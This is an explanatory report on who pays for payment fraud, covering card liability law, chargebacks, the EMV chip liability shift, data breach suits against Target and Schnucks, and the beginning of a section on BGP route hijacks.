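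The Second Circuit agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reported that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank at the argument on April 6, 2026. They had not ruled by early May, when Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) noted that courts in California had rejected Oetken's approach while other courts had followed it.

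The text of the exclusion favours James because it refers to transfers that banks make over a wire service. But Article 4A does not apply to a transfer if the federal Act governs any part of it, so a victory for James might remove the refund rules from the bank-to-bank leg of the same payment, with nothing obvious to replace them.

Even a complete victory would mostly help people whose accounts thieves had entered. Scam victims who make a transfer themselves have authorised it under the federal Act as well, so they have to find other claims, with mixed results. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer who lost $390,000 in a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let the suit proceed. A federal judge in New York dismissed a similar claim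 against Citibank by a Texas man whose family trusts had lost nearly $4 million to a romance scam (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*). James has also sued Early Warning, which operates the payment network Zelle, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. A New York judge refused to dismiss that case in July 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*).

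## Who pays when a stranger uses a payment card?

American law protects people whose cards a thief uses, but gives little help to people whom a fraudster persuades to send money. Since January 1971, credit card holders have owed at most $50 for purchases made without their permission. Debit card users have had similar protection since 1979 if they report the loss quickly. Visa and Mastercard's rules decide whether a bank or the merchant pays the rest. The cardholder's bank usually pays for fraud at a shop counter, and the merchant usually pays for fraud online.

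### One purchase, four contracts

Suppose a customer buys a $200 pair of headphones with a Visa card. The shop's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the shop's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request through Visa's network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough credit, then sends its approval back the same way. A day or two later the issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer credits the shop with perhaps $196. The issuer, Visa and the acquirer share the remaining $4.

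None of the four contracts behind this purchase is between the shop and the issuer, but the issuer can sometimes take the $200 back from the shop without suing. Visa's rules set out when an issuer may return a payment, and both banks have promised Visa to follow them. The acquirer can then take the money out of the shop's account under its contract with the shop. If the shop has closed and its account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, as the gym's bank did in the automated clearing house.

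### Cards that nobody had asked for

Bank of America began with a much simpler system, in which it was both issuer and acquirer. On September 18, 1958 it launched the BankAmericard by mailing cards to 60,000 residents of Fresno, California, who had received no notice, after signing up more than 300 merchants, according to Banker & Tradesman's *This Month in History*. The journalist Joe Nocera explains in 99% Invisible's *The Fresno Drop* that the bank could do this because no laws covered credit cards. It mailed more than two million cards across California in the first few years, according to Bunk's *How Did America Become the Nation of Credit Cards?*

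More than 20% of the debts became overdue, criminals learned to copy the cards, and merchants resented paying fees of 6%. a16z's *History of the Credit Card* (2019), a venture capital firm's short retelling, adds that the manager in charge quit within two years. The 20% doesn't separate fraud from customers who failed to pay, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for fraud alone. Because the bank served both the cardholder and the merchant in every purchase, it bore whatever it could not collect from cardholders.

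The programme became profitable within a few years, and other banks copied it. Shortly before Christmas 1966, Chicago's banks mailed out their own cards, and thousands ended up with criminals, according to The National's *At least the criminal credit card fiasco of 1966 had an upside*.

Card terms often made the cardholder liable for all of a thief's purchases until the issuer received notice of the loss, but courts treated these clauses differently, so it was unclear how much the cardholder owed. In *Union Oil v. Lull* (1960), the Oregon Supreme Court required an oil company to show that its dealers had taken reasonable care when they accepted the card. In *Texaco v. Goldstein* (1962), a New York court made the cardholder pay. If a thief stole an unrequested card from the mailbox, the intended recipient had agreed to no terms and so had a strong defence, but still had to persuade the bank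 that was sending the bills.

### What the cardholder owes

Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act on October 26, 1970 to limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit, in section 1643 of the U.S. Code, took effect 90 days later. Section 1642, which took effect immediately, allows a bank to issue a credit card only to someone who has asked for one, or to renew or replace a card the customer has already accepted.

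The issuer can charge even the $50 only if it told the cardholder about the possible liability and how to report a loss, and provided some way to identify the rightful user, such as a signature. Regulators take the identification requirement to mean that a cardholder owes nothing when a thief enters only the card number on a website. The cardholder also owes nothing for purchases made after reporting the loss, and a reasonable attempt to notify the issuer counts even if no employee reads the message. In court, the issuer must prove either that the cardholder authorised the purchase or that the issuer met all the conditions for charging the $50.

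The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 added a procedure for disputing a bill, which also covers goods that never arrived. The customer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, and cannot try to collect the disputed sum until then. A customer who misses the deadline is still liable for at most $50 of fraudulent charges. In *Crestar Bank v. Cheevers*, a bank sued a cardholder for $4,231.76, most of which he said he had not spent. The D.C. appeals court held that he did not have to use the billing procedure before contesting the charges in court.

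Debit cards, which take money straight from a bank account, come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It makes the customer's share depend on how quickly they report the problem:

| When the customer reports a lost or stolen card | Most they can owe on a credit card | Most they can owe on a debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the statement showing the theft | $50 | $500 |
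| After those 60 days | $50 | No limit on later withdrawals that a prompt report would have prevented |

In an example from the CFPB's official commentary, a thief takes $100 within the two business days and $600 afterwards, before the customer reports the loss. The customer owes $500, which is $50 of the $100 plus $450 of the $600. If the thief had taken $600 first and $100 afterwards, the customer would owe $150, because a prompt report would have prevented only the last $100 from being taken.

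Carelessness does not change a customer's liability limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. For business wire transfers, by contrast, a company usually bears the loss if the thief got in through the company's own computers. The reporting deadlines give customers a reason to notice when a card is missing, which only they can do easily.

A debit card holder who disputes a charge has already lost the money, unlike a credit card holder, so the bank has only ten business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it generally has to credit the account while it continues investigating, for up to 45 days, or 90 days for card purchases. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2021), a Federal Reserve publication, reported that bank examiners were still finding violations of these rules more than forty years after the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

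### A disputed $200 purchase

The statutes protect the cardholder from the issuer, but they do not settle whether the issuer can pass the loss to the merchant. That depends on the chargeback, the network's process for returning a disputed payment. Three Federal Reserve staff members set out the steps in Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. For the headphones they would go roughly like this:

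1. The cardholder tells the issuer that she did not buy them. The issuer takes the $200 off her bill and decides whether the network's rules let it recover the money.
2. If they do, the issuer sends a chargeback through the network, which rejects any that break its rules.
3. The acquirer takes $200 from the merchant's account, usually with a fee, and passes on the claim.
4. The merchant either accepts the loss or sends back evidence that the sale was genuine.
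5. The issuer looks at the evidence and either returns the $200 or insists on its claim.
6. If neither side gives way, the network decides.

The issuer commonly has 120 days from the purchase to start a fraud chargeback. Merchants have had about 30 days to respond at Visa and 45 at Mastercard. Some disputes take more than a year to resolve.

In a shop, the evidence that matters is the terminal's record that it read the card's chip. With that record the issuer normally has no right to a chargeback, so the shop keeps its $196 and the issuer bears the loss. (A shop whose terminal cannot read chips has usually borne the loss from counterfeit chip cards since October 2015.)

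If the thief bought the headphones online, the merchant normally pays, even though the issuer approved the sale. Approval confirms only that the account could pay, not that the right person was using it. Suppose the headphones cost the merchant $120 and the acquirer charges $20 for the chargeback and keeps its original fee. The merchant has received $196, returned $200, paid $20 and lost the goods:

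$196 − $200 − $20 − $120 = −$144.

An honest sale earns this merchant $76, so it takes about two more sales to make up for the theft.

The merchant can reply with proof that it delivered to the cardholder's address, or with records of the buyer's device. Since April 2023 Visa has also accepted two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card, if they match the disputed one in details such as the device and delivery address. This helps when a customer did buy the headphones but denies it. From October 2015 to September 2016, merchants in the study by Hayashi and colleagues recovered about 22% of the value of fraud chargebacks on sales without the card present. That is $43 on a $200 sale, so a reply may not be worth sending if the staff time costs more. The average includes merchants who never replied, so one with good evidence should do better.

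Hardly anyone would take this dispute to the last step. If the loser has to pay the network $500, a claimant with probability *p* of winning $200 gains on average only if 200*p* > 500(1 − *p*), or *p* > 71%.

Merchants' losses reflect these rules. In the year to September 2014, fraud chargebacks cost merchants $1.02 per $10,000 of sales with the card present and $14.17 per $10,000 without it, mostly online, telephone and mail orders. The sample covered only about a fifth of the Visa and Mastercard payments it was meant to represent and contained few online sales, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For debit card payments without the card present, the study's figures for 2015 imply that merchants bore about 80% of the losses.

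Chargebacks also understate what merchants lose, because many merchants refund customers who complain to them directly. In an industry survey cited by Hayashi and colleagues, such refunds made up 72% of online merchants' fraud losses in 2015. More recent Federal Reserve surveys of debit cards, which cover both shops and websites, put merchants' share of fraud losses at roughly half.

If the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, charging the online merchant makes some sense, because the merchant can hold a suspicious parcel and knows where it is going. But the issuer can see the rest of the cardholder's spending, and could notice if a customer who never buys electronics ordered five pairs of headphones in an hour. An issuer that can pass the loss back to the merchant has less reason to check for fraud, except to avoid annoying its customers.

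### American and British cash machines

A bank that bears fraud losses should work harder to prevent them. The best-known evidence on whether banks do comes from *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared disputed cash machine withdrawals in the United States and Britain. He reported that American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

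The British banks' confidence was misplaced. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. As the banks fought a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the admitted rate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a machine once a week for 50 years, or 2,600 times, would have about a one in four chance of a wrong debit.

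British bankers feared that an American rule would bring a flood of false claims. *Liability and Computer Security* (Anderson, 1994) reports that such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. It also reports that British banks had bought special hardware to protect customers' secret numbers, while most American banks just encrypted the numbers in ordinary software, even though they bore more of the losses.

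Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls being puzzled by this until the economist Hal Varian suggested in 2000 that the cause was moral hazard, where people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. On this view, British banks had grown careless because their customers bore the losses. Anderson then argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that American banks spent less on security, but more effectively, and suffered much less fraud.

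The evidence for lower fraud is thin. Anderson noted in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* in the early 1990s that most British banks appeared to keep no central record of disputed transactions. There was therefore no reliable British total to compare with an American one. The same article mentions an American bank whose fraud losses had tripled in a year to almost 1% of turnover, though this seems to refer to cards that relied on a signature.

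The spending claim rests largely on purchases of encryption hardware. These purchases don't include the cameras that American banks in riskier cities also bought for their cash machines. Anderson thought that British banks bought the hardware mainly to cite it when disputing customers' claims. If so, the liability rule affected what kind of security the banks bought, but that does not show that it reduced fraud.

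Anderson was also an expert witness for the customers suing the banks, and two countries can differ in many ways besides their liability rules. A later article, *Information Security Economics*, more cautiously suggests that the British problem "may have been" moral hazard.

The American rule was less generous in practice than Anderson described. Anderson traced it to *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), in which Dorothy Judd denied making $800 of withdrawals. She produced a letter from her employer saying she had been at work, and Citibank produced computer printouts. Judge Marmarellis had to decide "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine", and refused to treat the printouts as conclusive, partly because the bank's own witness had described malfunctions. But Congress had already put the burden of proof on banks in a 1978 Act. Its liability section took effect in February 1979, according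 to the U.S. Code's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2015), a year before the withdrawals from Judd's account. Marmarellis nevertheless looked forward to legislation, and cited a federal commission's recommendations with approval but did not apply them.

Other New York customers lost all or most of their claims in the same court. In 1981 Judge LeVine ruled for Citibank against a man named Feldman, who had withdrawn $50 from one machine. Someone withdrew another $200 from his account at the next machine 37 seconds later. LeVine inferred that Feldman had fallen for a common trick, in which a thief watches a customer enter the secret number and then persuades the customer to put the card into a second, supposedly jammed machine. Another customer, Pickman, recovered only $150 of $770 because she had not reported the first withdrawal in time.

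In *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981, published by Counsel Stack), another judge applied the 1978 Act to the same trick and reached the opposite result. A withdrawal counts as authorised if the customer gave the card and code to the person making it, but the victim had not knowingly given the thief the code. That distinction now matters to anyone who gives card details to an AI agent.

British law was closer to the American rule than British banks' behaviour suggested. According to *ATMs*, a web page by the barrister for the suing customers, the banks formally admitted in May 1993 that they had to prove that a customer had authorised each withdrawal, and that a computer entry was not proof. The banks' code of practice also accepted the burden of proof. But when a customer complained, banks considered it enough to say that their systems had been working. Some banks then tried to shift the risk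 by contract. In 2000, Gladman and two co-authors found terms for telephone and online banking that could make customers liable for payments they had not authorised.

The main difference between the American and British systems seems to have been who had to sue. An American bank that needed more time to investigate generally had to put the money back while it did so, but a British customer had to go to court to recover it, against a bank that held all the records. John Munden, a British policeman, complained about six withdrawals totalling £460 and was convicted of attempted fraud. Ross Anderson (1996), the defence's expert, reported that Munden's appeal succeeded in 1996 after his building society, the Halifax, refused to let Anderson examine its computers and the judge barred its computer evidence.

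In 2007 Alain Job sued the Halifax's parent bank over eight withdrawals totalling £2,100. The bank accepted that it had the burden of proof. It had destroyed his card and the cryptographic record that would have shown whether the machine had read the card's chip, but in June 2009 the judge accepted printouts from its log files and found for the bank. He ordered Job to pay £15,000 towards its costs. That November, new British regulations required banks to refund unauthorised payments immediately. They also provide that a bank's record of the card and PIN being used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

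## Did moving losses to the less secure party make card payments safer?

On October 1, 2015, the American card networks started charging shops for counterfeit fraud that a chip terminal would have stopped. Chip use then rose from less than 5% of in-person payments on credit and ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. But counterfeiters took about as much of each dollar spent in shops with Visa and Mastercard debit cards in 2021 as in 2015.

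### Copying a stripe and copying a chip

A magnetic stripe holds the account number, the expiry date and a short security code, which stay the same for the life of the card. A thief who copies this data once, with a device hidden in a fuel pump or a program planted on a shop's tills, can write it onto a blank card that the terminal cannot distinguish from the original.

Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed it. Each card contains a computer with a secret key that never leaves it. For each purchase, the chip uses the key to compute a one-time code, and the issuer checks the code by doing the same calculation. A thief who intercepts the code cannot use it for another purchase, so stolen data is not enough to make a working copy of the chip.

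The chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in a number, and it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card unless the card also requires a PIN. American chip cards kept their stripes so that they would work in shops without chip terminals, and a thief could copy the stripe and use the copy in one of those shops. A chip terminal detects from the stripe that the card should have a chip and prompts the customer to use it. But if the chip seems to be broken, the terminal may accept the stripe, so counterfeiters damage the chips on their copies.

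### Who should buy first?

The American card industry had about 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals to replace, according to *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015). A terminal cost $200 to $1,000, so replacing the terminals alone would cost $2.4 billion to $12 billion. A chip card could cost ten times as much to make as a stripe card.

Fraud cost roughly $10 for every $10,000 spent on credit cards and signature debit cards. A shop that took $300,000 a year on cards could expect about $300 of fraud. Issuers bore most of that loss, so the shop would save almost nothing by buying a terminal. Chip cards would save an issuer money only on purchases in shops that had bought terminals.

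Elsewhere, governments often broke this deadlock. Britain began switching to chips in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, France switched between 2003 and 2006, and Canada began in 2008. In the United States no public authority required chips, so the networks used their rulebooks. Visa (2011) announced on August 9 that it would shift liability for counterfeit fraud in October 2015, and described the United States as the only country without such a commitment. Mastercard, American Express and Discover had announced the same date by the end of 2012.

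Under the new rule, the loss from a counterfeit card in a shop falls as follows:

| | Merchant's terminal reads chips | Merchant's terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **Issuer gave the customer a chip card** | Issuer pays | Merchant pays, through its acquirer |
| **Issuer gave the customer a stripe card** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

The issuer had previously paid in all four cases. The U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S* (2019) states that the party with the better technology wins the dispute, and that the issuer bears the loss if there is a tie.

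An issuer now gained from chip cards wherever its customers shopped, because copies of its cards would mostly fail at chip terminals and merchants would pay for the fraud at stripe terminals. Once enough customers carried chip cards, shops also had a reason to install chip terminals. If copied chip cards caused $200 of a shop's $300 in yearly fraud, a $500 terminal would pay for itself in two and a half years.

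Mastercard, American Express and Discover also make the merchant pay for fraud on a stolen card if the card calls for a PIN and the terminal can't take one. Visa left those losses with the issuer. The difference mattered less because most American banks issued chip cards that asked for a signature. Alter and Neumann report that few banks wanted to issue the only card in a customer's wallet that needed a PIN.

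The liability shift reached cash machines and fuel pumps later. The U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017) dates Mastercard's rule for cash machines to October 2016 and Visa's to October 2017. Fuel pumps were expensive to convert, and Visa postponed its date for them from October 2017 to October 2020, then to April 2021 because of the pandemic. Mastercard reported that pumps accounted for 17% of its American in-person fraud losses by the end of 2019, as criminals moved to pumps, where magnetic stripes still worked.

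### Fraud in shops after 2015

The best later figures cover debit cards and come from surveys of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whose cards account for over two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. Hayashi used these figures to distinguish two kinds of network in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally relied on a signature, which they stopped requiring in 2018. Networks that began as cash machine networks, such as STAR and NYCE, traditionally use a PIN.

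| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| PIN networks | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud on all cards was about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on Visa, Mastercard and Discover, from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.50 in 2021, and reached $4.80 in 2023. Chips without PINs could not stop this kind of fraud. All in-person fraud on these three networks was $14.20 per $10,000 in 2023, compared with $5.10 on the PIN networks, $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area.

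Hayashi suspects that card skimming, the theft of stripe data with devices hidden in pumps and terminals, helps explain why counterfeiting rose again after 2017. The liability shift made it expensive for merchants to keep stripe-only terminals, but no rule imposed a similar cost on issuers that kept putting stripes on cards.

The chips may have prevented some fraud despite these figures, because fraud was already rising before the shift and might have kept rising without them. In-person fraud on credit cards rose from about $8.90 per $10,000 in 2012 to $14.27 in 2015. No comparable estimates exist for credit cards after 2016, so the debit figures are not enough to determine how much fraud the chips prevented overall.

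### Fraud prevented and fraud moved

In the first full year after the shift, card payments seemed to become safer in shops but less safe online. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in-person fraud on credit and debit cards fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

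Those totals partly reflect higher spending. If the 2015 fraud rates had applied to 2016 spending, fraud that year would have been about $3.79 billion in person and $3.77 billion remotely. Actual in-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower, and remote fraud was $0.80 billion higher. By this estimate, the extra remote fraud offset about nine-tenths of the in-person reduction.

But some of the online increase would have happened anyway. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2025) shows that remote debit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the shift, and then by less than $2 over the next two years. If chips had driven thieves online in large numbers, the increase should have sped up. Hayashi suggests that it didn't because thieves could still copy stripes, so they had less need to move online, and because American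 online merchants already had better fraud detection than merchants elsewhere did ten years earlier.

The shift from counterfeit to remote fraud is clearer in Britain. Counterfeit fraud there fell 56% between 2005 and 2013, while remote fraud rose 79% from 2005 to its peak in 2008, when online merchants began to use better detection tools. So when fraud moves to a new target, the increase there can be temporary if someone has a reason to secure it.

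Under the card networks' rules, merchants normally pay for fraud in online sales, but the loss shifts to the issuer if the merchant uses 3D Secure, which asks the buyer for a one-time password, a PIN or a fingerprint. The rule resembles the one for chips, but American merchants have made much less use of it. The extra step at checkout makes some customers give up, and a merchant that loses $20 of profit each time may prefer to bear some fraud. Online fraud made up 54% of American debit fraud losses in 2023.

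### Whose losses fell?

The clearest effect of the shift was on who paid for fraud. Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' fraud losses per dollar of sales on in-store signature payments rose sixfold between the year to September 2014 and the year to September 2016. Overall fraud on stripe payments had not increased, so the new rule was the main cause. For every $10,000 of sales, merchants lost more than $9 on stripe payments and about two cents on payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal.

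The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives a longer view, taking shops and online sales together. Total debit fraud rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023. Over the same years the issuers' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, and the merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives each party's loss per $10,000:

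| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |

Issuers lost almost the same amount per dollar in both years, so merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase. The Federal Reserve attributes the rise in merchants' losses largely to the growth of online shopping, where merchants already paid for most fraud.

The rise in cardholders' losses is surprising because the law that limits them did not change. Prepaid cards account for part of the rise, because fraud on them is very high and their holders bear more than half of the losses. But cardholders' losses also rose on ordinary debit cards. Hayashi can't identify the cause and suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report problems. The $50 legal limit depends on prompt reporting, so it protects people less than it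 appears to.

### The merchants' case

Merchants had objected from the start. When Visa announced its own plan in 2011, a group of 50 large retailers, including Walmart and McDonald's, was already trying to build support for a common security standard. The group complained that separate announcements would produce different rules and timetables, American Banker reported.

When the liability shift took effect, some merchants had bought chip terminals but could not use them because the terminals had not been certified to process chip payments. The queues for certification were long, particularly for small and medium-sized shops. Until its terminal was certified, a merchant was as liable as one that had not bought a terminal. From 2016 to April 2018, Visa gave merchants some relief by barring issuers from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25, or more than ten fraudulent purchases on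 one account.

Visa executive Stephanie Ericksen responded for the network in PYMNTS's *Visa's Take On The EMV Chargeback Debate*, saying that merchants had had more than four years' notice and that few chargebacks were invalid. Some merchants suspected that issuers had started to approve doubtful purchases now that they no longer bore the loss. Ericksen answered that approval rates had held steady, and that issuers had to close the account and replace the card each time they charged back a counterfeit purchase.

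B & R Supermarket, a Florida grocer, sued the four networks in March 2016 in *B & R Supermarket v. Visa*. It alleged that they had broken antitrust law by agreeing on nearly identical rules that took effect on the same day. It argued that if the networks had competed, merchants could have steered customers towards those with more lenient terms. The networks said they had each decided separately.

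A trial would have been risky for the merchants. Federal antitrust law generally gives damages only to whoever paid directly, but a chargeback goes first to the acquirer, which then collects from the merchant. Payment Expert (2025) also mentions the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), which requires courts to consider a card network's effects on cardholders as well as merchants. A rule that hurt merchants could therefore survive if it helped cardholders enough.

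All four networks settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Visa is paying $119.7 million, Mastercard $79.8 million, American Express $20 million and Discover $12.2 million, for a total of $231.7 million, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*. The money is for merchants with unreimbursed chargebacks from the first two years of the liability shift. The court had dismissed the remaining claims against the issuing banks. It never decided whether the networks had broken the law, and the liability shift remains in force.

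Adam Levitin, an American law professor, had made a broader criticism in *Private Disordering?* (2010), before the United States adopted chips. Private rules should allocate losses well if the people affected can bargain over them, but Levitin argued that card network rules do not come from such bargaining. A merchant that rejects Visa's terms has to turn away customers who want to pay by Visa, and most merchants cannot afford to do that. The network therefore tends to put losses on whoever is least able to leave, even when another party could prevent them more cheaply.

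In its defense, the chip rule put the loss on a party that could prevent it. When a customer has a chip card, only the merchant can supply the terminal that uses the chip, and the two-cent figure shows how completely a terminal removed the merchant's losses. Merchants also benefit from a network that customers trust, and the networks' need for merchants somewhat limits how harsh the rules can be.

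Levitin's argument seems stronger for the fees merchants pay than for the liability rule itself. The fees on every sale already include something for fraud, as the Merchants Payments Coalition complains in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*. For large banks' debit cards, the Federal Reserve caps the issuer's fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with one more cent for banks that meet fraud prevention standards. The Fed included the 0.05% to reflect issuers' fraud losses, and at $5 per $10,000 it almost exactly matches what those issuers lost in 2023. Merchants were in effect covering the issuers' fraud losses on top of their own, which leaves issuers with less reason to pay for PINs or to give up the stripe.

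### When a thief takes the whole database

Thieves stole much of the data they put on counterfeit cards from merchants' computers, then used the cards at other shops. A chargeback deals with a single purchase, so it does not move the loss to the shop with the poor security. The card networks have a separate system for recovering losses from that shop.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card networks first published together in 2004, has twelve main requirements. Merchants must, for instance, restrict access to card data, encrypt it when they send it over public networks, and never keep security codes after a purchase goes through. Each merchant promises its acquirer that it will comply, and the largest merchants need an outside assessment every year. To reward merchants for using chip terminals, Visa excused them from the yearly validation from October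 2012 if at least 75% of their Visa transactions came from those terminals, though they still had to follow the standard.

After a breach, investigators check whether the merchant met the standard. If it did not, the network can charge the acquirer an assessment, part of which goes to issuers for fraud and replacement cards. The acquirer then collects from the merchant under their contract. So an issuer in Oregon can recover money from a grocer in Missouri without suing anyone, but the network sets the amount by formula.

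In late 2013, thieves used a contractor's stolen login to enter the retailer Target's network and put software on its tills that copied the stripe data of about 40 million cards. Target had passed its PCI DSS assessment that September. The trade groups for banks and credit unions estimated that replacing cards had cost their members more than $200 million.

The issuers sued Target instead of relying on the networks' formulas. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota, Paul Magnuson, allowed their negligence claim to proceed, along with a claim under a 2007 Minnesota law that makes a business reimburse issuers if thieves take card data it should not have kept. Mastercard had negotiated a $19 million deal with Target, but it collapsed in 2015 because too few issuers accepted. Target then agreed to pay Visa's issuers up to $67 million, and settled with Mastercard's issuers and the remaining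 banks for about $39 million. The settlements came to at most $2.65 for each stolen card, but the $39 million was about twice the amount in Mastercard's failed deal.

The issuers who sued the grocery chain Schnucks over its smaller breach got nothing beyond the networks' payments. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit had to predict how Illinois and Missouri courts would rule, and neither state had a statute like Minnesota's. The issuers argued that Schnucks had broken its promise to follow PCI DSS, but Schnucks had made that promise to its acquirer and payment processor, not to them.

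If issuers can recover only through the networks' remedies, losses stay where the contracts put them, which makes them easier for everyone to insure. The merchant's incentive to protect card data then also depends on the contracts. Schnucks' incentive was low because a clause in its contract limited what it owed its acquirer and processor. In 2017 another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, held that the clause capped Schnucks' share of the issuers' losses at $500,000.

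Suppose a chain has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost issuers $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so a $50,000 security system that prevents the breach is worth buying. If the chain's liability to the issuers is capped at $500,000, however, its expected liability to them is only $5,000 a year. It would still have other reasons to buy the system, since a breach also brings investigations, customer lawsuits and lost sales. Target put its own costs at $292 million before insurance, nearly three times what it paid the issuers.

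## Who pays when one internet network diverts another's traffic?

When one internet network sends another's traffic the wrong way, the loss usually stays with the people who were trying to use the connection, because the networks have signed no common rules. Visa, by contrast, can charge a grocer's bank for stolen card data because the bank has signed Visa's rules. Network operators have put most of their effort into stopping false routes and very little into deciding who should pay for them. In North America, the liability terms that the address registry attached to its security data probably slowed the work of stopping false routes.

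### How a false route spreads

The internet consists of more than 80,000 separately run networks, each with its own number. They find each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic for a block of addresses. The neighbours add their own numbers to the announcement and pass it on, until routers all over the world hold a route to that block. Huston (2025), in *Analysis of a Route Leak*, points out that a network can join without permission or proof of competence.

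Engineers show the size of a block of internet addresses with a number after a slash, which is how many leading binary digits the addresses share. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, so a /22 block fixes the first 22 and leaves ten free, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 addresses. A /24 block has 256.

Suppose a hardware chain's network announces a /22 block that includes its online shop, and a stranger's network announces the /24 inside it that contains the shop. A router that has both routes sends traffic along the more specific one, however long that path is, so customers in every country reach the stranger's equipment. If the stranger announces the whole /22 instead, routers choose between the two routes mostly on cost and distance, and the stranger gets only part of the traffic.

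BGP itself cannot check whether a network has the right to the addresses it announces. When it came into use in the early 1990s, there were fewer than 2,000 networks, mostly at universities and government bodies, and they could rely on trust, according to the Communications Sector Coordinating Council's *Deploying Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (2025), an American industry guide. The guide gives a current figure of nearly seven routing incidents a day.

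Some diversions are hijacks and others are leaks. According to xTom's *What Is BGP Route Leak Detection* (2026), a hijack usually involves a network announcing addresses it does not hold. In a leak, a network passes on a genuine route to a neighbour that should not have received it. For example, a small company might buy connections from two carriers and announce to one the routes it learned from the other, which amounts to offering to carry traffic between them over its office line. Hijackers are often criminals, while a leak almost always comes from a missing filter, but the owner of a website that goes offline loses the same amount either way.

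### Two accidents and a theft

On April 25, 1997, a router at MAI Network Services, a small American internet provider, received many routes from a customer, split them into /24 blocks and announced them as its own. Other networks' routers preferred these more specific routes to the real ones, so traffic for much of the internet went to MAI and got no further. MAI's staff soon unplugged the router, but copies of the false routes kept circulating for hours. Operators still call the incident AS7007, after MAI's network number. An MAI engineer explained the mistake and apologised on the operators' mailing list.

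On February 22, 2008, Pakistan's telecoms regulator ordered the country's providers to block YouTube. Two days later Pakistan Telecom began announcing a route for 256 of YouTube's addresses that led nowhere. It meant to affect only its own customers, but its carrier, PCCW Global in Hong Kong, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer the route for the smaller block of addresses, so they chose Pakistan Telecom's /24 (256 addresses) over YouTube's /22 (1,024 addresses). After 80 minutes YouTube's engineers announced the same /24, and then two /25 blocks, each half that size. The incident ended 2 hours and 14 minutes after it began, when PCCW withdrew all the routes that came from Pakistan Telecom.

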